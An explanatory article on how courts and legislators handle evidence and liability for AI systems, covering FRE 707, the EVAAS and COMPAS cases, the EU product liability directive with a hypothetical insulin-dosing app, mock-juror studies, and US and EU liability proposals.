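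In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft, which would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The judge could rely on other proof only in "exceptional circumstances". The draft would also require advance notice to the other side.

The committee planned to consult technology experts in October on whether any such rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was at least three years from taking effect, so for now the lender and its opponents have to use Rule 702 and the older rules on authenticity.

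The new draft may still influence judges. Its explanatory note suggests that they ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and what records the system keeps and deletes. It also suggests asking whether independent evaluators have examined the system and whether the other side has enough information about how it works. The lender could answer most of these questions from its test reports, logs and outside audit.

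### Two secret scores

A judge may have to decide whether the evidence is enough for a trial. At this stage, called summary judgment, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the side that wants a trial, not which side is right. This partly explains why two well-known rulings on secret scores differ.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that uses pupils' earlier test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not verify the scores. The teachers said this deprived them of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the state takes away something important, such as a public job.

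In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith let that claim go to trial. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could have produced a wrong score, and the teachers had no way to find such an error. The district could not easily correct a wrong score either, because the calculation linked the teachers' scores to each other. Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including the argument that it was irrational to use the system at all.

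Judge Smith did not think SAS had to publish its algorithm. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes him as writing that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" of basing employment decisions on secret algorithms. The case settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge.

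Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer would not reveal how the program weighed defendants' answers. Loomis argued that this made the scores impossible to challenge, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016.

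The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into his scores, much of which came from his own answers and his criminal record. The sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Houston's teachers could not recalculate or correct their scores, and the district could seek to dismiss them because of those scores. The teachers needed only to show that they had a case for trial, whereas Loomis was trying to overturn a sentence.

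Wisconsin's judges must now give reasons for a sentence that are independent of COMPAS scores, and may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Reports that contain the scores must carry written warnings that COMPAS's weights are secret, that no study has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that there are concerns it may overstate the risk of minority offenders.

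These limits are hard to apply. A judge who reads that the scores may overstate a defendant's risk does not learn by how much. It is also unclear what a score contributes to a sentence if it is not allowed to affect whether the defendant is imprisoned or for how long. Checking the inputs solves only part of the problem, because the defendant still cannot challenge the secret weights.

Later courts have not settled the matter. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year a Kansas appeals court held in *State v. Walls* that a defendant was entitled to see the full questionnaire behind his risk score, because otherwise he could not check its accuracy. The decision is consistent with the Wisconsin ruling, since Loomis had been able to check his answers. In 2018 Iowa's Supreme Court left the due process question open because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing.

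Courts have also differed on access to the secret part of COMPAS. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal court in New York ordered the developer to disclose some of its data and formulas to an expert for prisoners who were challenging parole refusals. A protective order kept the material confidential. Loomis had not obtained such disclosure, though his case differed because he was challenging his sentence rather than a parole system.

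The Houston ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let similar due process claims proceed against people involved in Michigan's automated search for unemployment fraud. A state review had found that about 93% of the system's fully automated fraud findings were wrong. The main complaint in *Cahoo* was that people accused of fraud had no proper notice or hearing, so the case would have been strong even if the algorithm had been public.

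These due process claims worked against public bodies. A private lender does not owe its customers constitutional due process, so the loan applicants would have to rely on credit, consumer or discrimination law.

### An explanation, an error rate or both

The draft note to Rule 707 comes closest to a general answer. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the evidence can overcome this with both expert testimony on how the system was trained and validation studies that show a low error rate. The note contains no matching exception for an explainable system that is often wrong.

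The error rate has to come from a representative set of cases. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that patients who appeal against refusals win more than 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be about 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. The reversals are good evidence that something went wrong in those cases, but they don't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A random sample of all refusals would give a much better estimate of the overall error rate.

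For the immigrants suing the lender, the comparison of approval rates matters most, and an explanation helps them show that the address factor caused the gap. The applicant with the mistyped form needs the stored application and a rerun of the model, because neither the comparison nor an explanation would settle that case.

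## How liability rules treat missing evidence

If nobody had kept the application form showing the correct "four years", the applicant would struggle to prove the clerk's mistake. A claimant normally has to prove the facts, so missing evidence usually helps the defendant, even when the defendant failed to keep it. EU law on defective products now reverses part of this.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. Like the old one, it imposes strict liability on the manufacturer of a defective product, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. It adds several rebuttable presumptions and rules on disclosing evidence.

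### What the directive covers

Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud and whether or not the user pays. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. The directive covers an app that calculates the wrong dose of a medicine but not an e-book that gives the wrong dose, because information is not a product.

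People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Companies cannot claim. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive on their own, so someone refused a loan has no claim under it, even if the lender's model is badly biased. If the lender's app deleted family photos from their phone, they could claim for the photos, but for the refusal itself they still have to rely on data protection, credit or discrimination law.

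A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as the instructions, foreseeable misuse and whether the product can keep learning after release. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove the old one was defective.

### When the new rules start

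The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, but an old app can come under the new rules if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. If a maker released a dosing app for adults in 2025 and extended it to children in 2027, the extended app would probably count as a new product.

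Each member state has to turn the directive into national law by the same date. The German parliament was due to vote on its law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week confirmed that it had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas reports that the German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late because its draft was out for consultation until 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

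The delay affects anyone injured by a new app in Austria. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, but Austria's current act defines a product as a physical thing, which makes it hard to interpret as covering an app. An injured person might have to claim damages from the Austrian state for its delay.

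### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The manufacturer can ask for the claimant's evidence in a similar way.

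Recital 42, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, adds that a manufacturer may have to create documents for the case by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A court could order the maker of a dosing app to list every complaint about low blood sugar by app version, or to present its data in an understandable form instead of handing over raw data. The wording does not obviously cover running new tests.

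This is still narrower than American discovery, but it is a large change for some countries. According to Mondaq, German civil procedure has generally not required disclosure on this scale.

Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then provides these presumptions:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
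| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | The defect caused the damage |
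| Despite disclosure, proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut every one of them. None requires proof of intent, unlike the harshest American sanctions for lost electronic records.

### A dosing app harms a patient

Suppose that in January 2029 a company releases an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The app uses a neural network and is a medical device that an outside body has to assess, so it is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

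A woman with reduced kidney function enters her blood sugar and her lunch into an insulin-dosing app. The app recommends 9 units of insulin, and she injects them. An hour later she faints and breaks her hip, and the hospital finds that her blood sugar is dangerously low. Her doctor thinks 6 units would have been right, because insulin stays in the body longer when the kidneys work poorly. She has a screenshot of the recommendation.

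An extra 3 units is probably too small an error to count as an obvious malfunction. If the app had recommended 90 units, she could have relied on that presumption. As it is, her position depends on the evidence the maker can and will produce:

| Situation | What the court presumes | What she still has to show | What could rebut the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker withholds its tests | A defect | Her injury and the causal link | Convincing proof from elsewhere that the app is safe for patients like her |
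| The maker discloses its tests, but the app lacks the logging that the law requires | A defect, once she proves that the logging is missing | Her injury and the causal link | Tests strong enough to show that the app is safe anyway |
| The maker discloses everything, but nobody can explain the model | A defect, the causal link or both, if proof is excessively difficult | Her injury, and that whatever the court is to presume is likely | Proof of safe dosing, or of another cause |

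**The maker withholds its tests.** The screenshot, the hospital record and the doctor's opinion should make her claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to disclose how it tested the app on people with kidney disease. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing, since the court can keep the tests confidential.

The court then presumes that the app was defective, but not that the defect caused her injury. The presumption about typical damage may help her, because too much insulin causes low blood sugar. The maker could object that nobody has identified the defect, so nobody can say what damage it typically causes. The sensible answer would be to presume the defect that the withheld tests could have revealed, which here is that the app overdoses people with weak kidneys. No court has ruled on this yet.

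A maker that never tested the app on such patients has no results to withhold, so the claimant would have to show that a mandatory safety rule required those tests. If the maker ran the tests but deleted the results before she sued, the law is less clear, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal and leaves other sanctions to national law.

**The required logging is missing.** Recital 46 says a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that the law requires. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them as guidance, and this one makes it harder for the maker to argue that logging rules are unrelated to overdoses.

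The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so if the maker had released the app in 2027 and left its design unchanged, the claimant would have to find another law that required logging. The recital also concerns a product that is not equipped to keep logs, so she could not clearly rely on the recital if the app kept a proper log and the maker lost the file.

The maker might try to rebut the presumption with its tests. Suppose it had checked 1,000 randomly chosen meals eaten by people with reduced kidney function and found no overdose of 3 units or more. The true rate of such overdoses could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. Someone who uses the app for three meals a day takes about 1,100 doses a year, so at that rate they would receive about three dangerous doses a year. To show that a user could expect fewer than one in ten years, the maker would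 need to check about 33,000 meals without finding such an overdose.

Suppose the maker discloses everything and the log confirms that the claimant entered everything correctly, but the maker's own engineers can't say why the network chose 9 units. Under recital 48, she has to argue why proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that it is. She also doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make her case harder to prove.

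She still has to show that a defect is likely. Her expert could do this without understanding the network, by entering many patients' details into the app and comparing its doses with those that specialists recommend. If the app gives at least 3 units too many to 30 of 200 patients with weak kidneys, but to only 3 of 200 with healthy kidneys, a defect looks likely. The directive sets no threshold for "likely", but it treats the usual national standard of proof, often a high degree of probability, as too strict.

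The app's maker can still look for another cause. Many insulin pens store the time and size of each injection, and the court can order the user to hand over that data. If the pen recorded a second injection ten minutes after the first, the app may not have caused the harm.

Under these rules, opacity mainly disadvantages the maker. If the app used a readable formula, an expert could see whether it reduced the dose for weak kidneys. The claimant might then find it easier to prove a defect, but she might also lose the benefit of the lower standard, because proof would no longer be excessively difficult. The maker of a safe app would therefore be in a stronger position if the app were readable.

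### Why proof of care is not a defence

Now suppose the maker checked 33,000 meals, paid for an outside audit and kept perfect records. If the app was nevertheless defective and injured her, the maker is liable. Article 11 contains no defence of having taken reasonable care. The main defences it does contain are these:

- **The maker did not put the product on the market or into service.** This could help a company whose unfinished software someone had stolen.
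- **The defect probably arose later.** This rarely helps with apps, because it does not cover defects in software or updates within the maker's control, or a lack of updates needed for safety. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.
- **Compliance with the law caused the defect.** The law would have to require the dangerous feature. It is not enough that the app passed its official assessment.
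- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The maker has to prove that it was undiscoverable given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The last defence comes closest to protecting a careful maker, but it depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the maker knew. If an accessible study had described the problem with weak kidneys in 2027, the maker could not escape liability by showing that its staff had searched the literature carefully and missed it. Member states may remove this defence for certain kinds of product. The maker cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use.

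Good records still matter because they let the maker comply with a disclosure order, avoid the presumption for missing logs and reconstruct what the patient entered. If the patient ignored a safety update, the records can support reducing her compensation. They may also help the maker recover money from the supplier of a faulty component. A court may treat a product as defective if it comes from the same series as one already proven defective, so the maker needs to know which patients used which version.

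Records can also prove the patient's case. If test results show that the app overdosed people with weak kidneys, the maker has to disclose those results once the court orders it to. If the maker withholds them, the court will presume the defect anyway.

### When reasonable care is the issue

The patient might also sue the clinic that told her to use the app. The directive doesn't cover services such as medical treatment, so she would normally have to prove negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that in both the United States and Germany this generally means proving a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury. The standard of care is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. American juries often decide between rival experts,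 while German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

Evidence of checking is no defence for the maker, but it is central to whether the clinic is liable. Suppose that, before adopting the app, the clinic compared the app's doses with its specialists' doses for 300 patients, including 60 with weak kidneys, and found no serious errors. The clinic might well win, even though the maker has to pay for a defect that the clinic's check missed.

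If the clinic kept no records, the patient may be unable to prove what it failed to do. National law sometimes helps the patient. In Germany, if a doctor does not record a medically necessary step, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. That rule could cover an unrecorded blood test, but whether it covers the clinic's decision to adopt an app is less certain.

### How mock jurors judged doctors who used AI

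Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have studied hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and co-authors asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

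The researchers randomly varied what each participant read about AI. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient was:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly three-quarters |

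The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate. If an AI system clears scans from 1,000 patients and 10 of those patients have a bleed, its false omission rate is 1%. Bernstein thinks jurors tend to imagine AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes.

In these cases, the error rate influenced the jurors even though nobody had explained how the system reached its result. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore keep records of the system's error rates, preferably measured on the hospital's own patients. But jurors may give an average too much weight. They can't tell from a false omission rate of 1% whether this bleed was easy to see.

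The same team then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects the verdict. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in each version, and only the radiologist's procedure differed. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, without the AI.

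AJMC (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice also takes time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI because it counts against them if they are wrong, and that patients will undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

Tacconelli and colleagues studied a case closer to the dosing app. A doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision:

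| Advice and response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults. Participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting AI advice to give the standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they judged doctors about the same whether they accepted or rejected it, which suggests that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following such advice.

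The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards calling the doctor reasonable in all four situations. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians, like the other groups, responded to both the AI's advice and the standard dose. The evidence is weaker than for the US adults because the physicians rated accepting either dose almost the same and the sample was small. The data are also from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

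All of these participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. Even so, a doctor who overrides an AI system's advice would be wise to record the reason at the time.

### Defences for following a recognised framework

Some American lawmakers want to protect companies that follow a recognised method of managing AI risks. Colorado's repealed 2024 act presumed that compliant companies had used reasonable care. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, goes further by presuming reasonable care from the start, and the attorney general has to rebut that presumption.

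The Texas law also gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, outside feedback or guidelines from a state agency. Discovery through an internal review counts too, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Following the framework is not enough on its own, because the company must also have discovered the violation.

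These protections have limited effect. The law mainly bans intentional wrongs, such as using AI with intent to discriminate, and states that a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. A presumption of reasonable care adds little when carelessness is not a violation. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so the defence would not apply to an injured patient's ordinary negligence claim. The app's maker could still cite the framework as evidence of its care.

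The argument for such defences is that companies have more reason to look for problems if a bad test result is less likely to count against them. With a recognised framework, a small company also knows in advance what the law expects, and jurors are less likely to decide with hindsight that a test must have been inadequate because it missed a fault. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the aim as protecting the public while encouraging the safe advancement of AI.

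The main objection is that a company can follow a good procedure and still release a bad product. NIST's framework helps organisations find and manage risks, but it sets no maximum error rate for a dosing app. If compliance blocked the patient's claim, she would go uncompensated for an injury that the maker was better placed to prevent. "Substantially complies" is also vague enough to cause disputes.

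The wording of the Texas defence does not require a company to fix the violation. The attorney general already cannot sue a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of being notified and documents the repair, so the defence matters mostly for violations that a company could not fix or chose not to fix. It would be better to protect only companies that correct what they find, as US credit law does with its privilege for self-tests.

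An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect the developers of the most powerful models from liability for certain "critical harms". A developer would qualify if it had published and followed a safety protocol, published a transparency report and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions could therefore escape liability for a disaster caused by its carelessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the conditions were a "very low" bar and that the bill, which OpenAI backed, was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require public safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

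The EU directive treats compliance as evidence instead. A court must consider the relevant safety rules when it decides whether a product is defective, and breaking one can lead to a presumption against the maker. A maker that follows them all can still lose. This approach is better for compensation claims, because the patient's medical bills are the same whether or not the maker followed the rules. A compliance defence is easier to justify against a fine, which is supposed to punish misconduct.

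### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have helped people with losses the product liability directive doesn't cover, including those from discrimination, if national law allowed compensation.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the provider or deployer refused, the court could have presumed that they had breached the relevant duty of care. If a claimant showed a breach and proved that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach had led to the output, provided this was reasonably likely.

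This might have helped the refused applicant. If the lender had a legal duty to test its model for bias and refused to disclose any results, the court could have presumed that the lender had breached the duty. It could also have presumed that the breach had led to the score of 550, if that was reasonably likely. The applicant would still have had to prove a loss that national law compensates, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan.

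The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in its drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over AI liability in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. The Greens also want AI companies to be liable for harm, as makers of other products are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

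Kokalari has a point that new rules are hard to design before anyone has seen how the existing ones work in practice. But the AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, and its fines do not compensate victims. The new product liability directive already covers AI products that injure people, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The gap is in other kinds of loss and in harm to companies.

After the break-in at Hugging Face last summer, for example, Hugging Face could not use the product liability directive because it is a company, and OpenAI could argue that it had not yet put the models it was testing on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

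The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, listed the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Parliament can't revive the directive alone, because only the Commission can formally propose it. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous AI agents.
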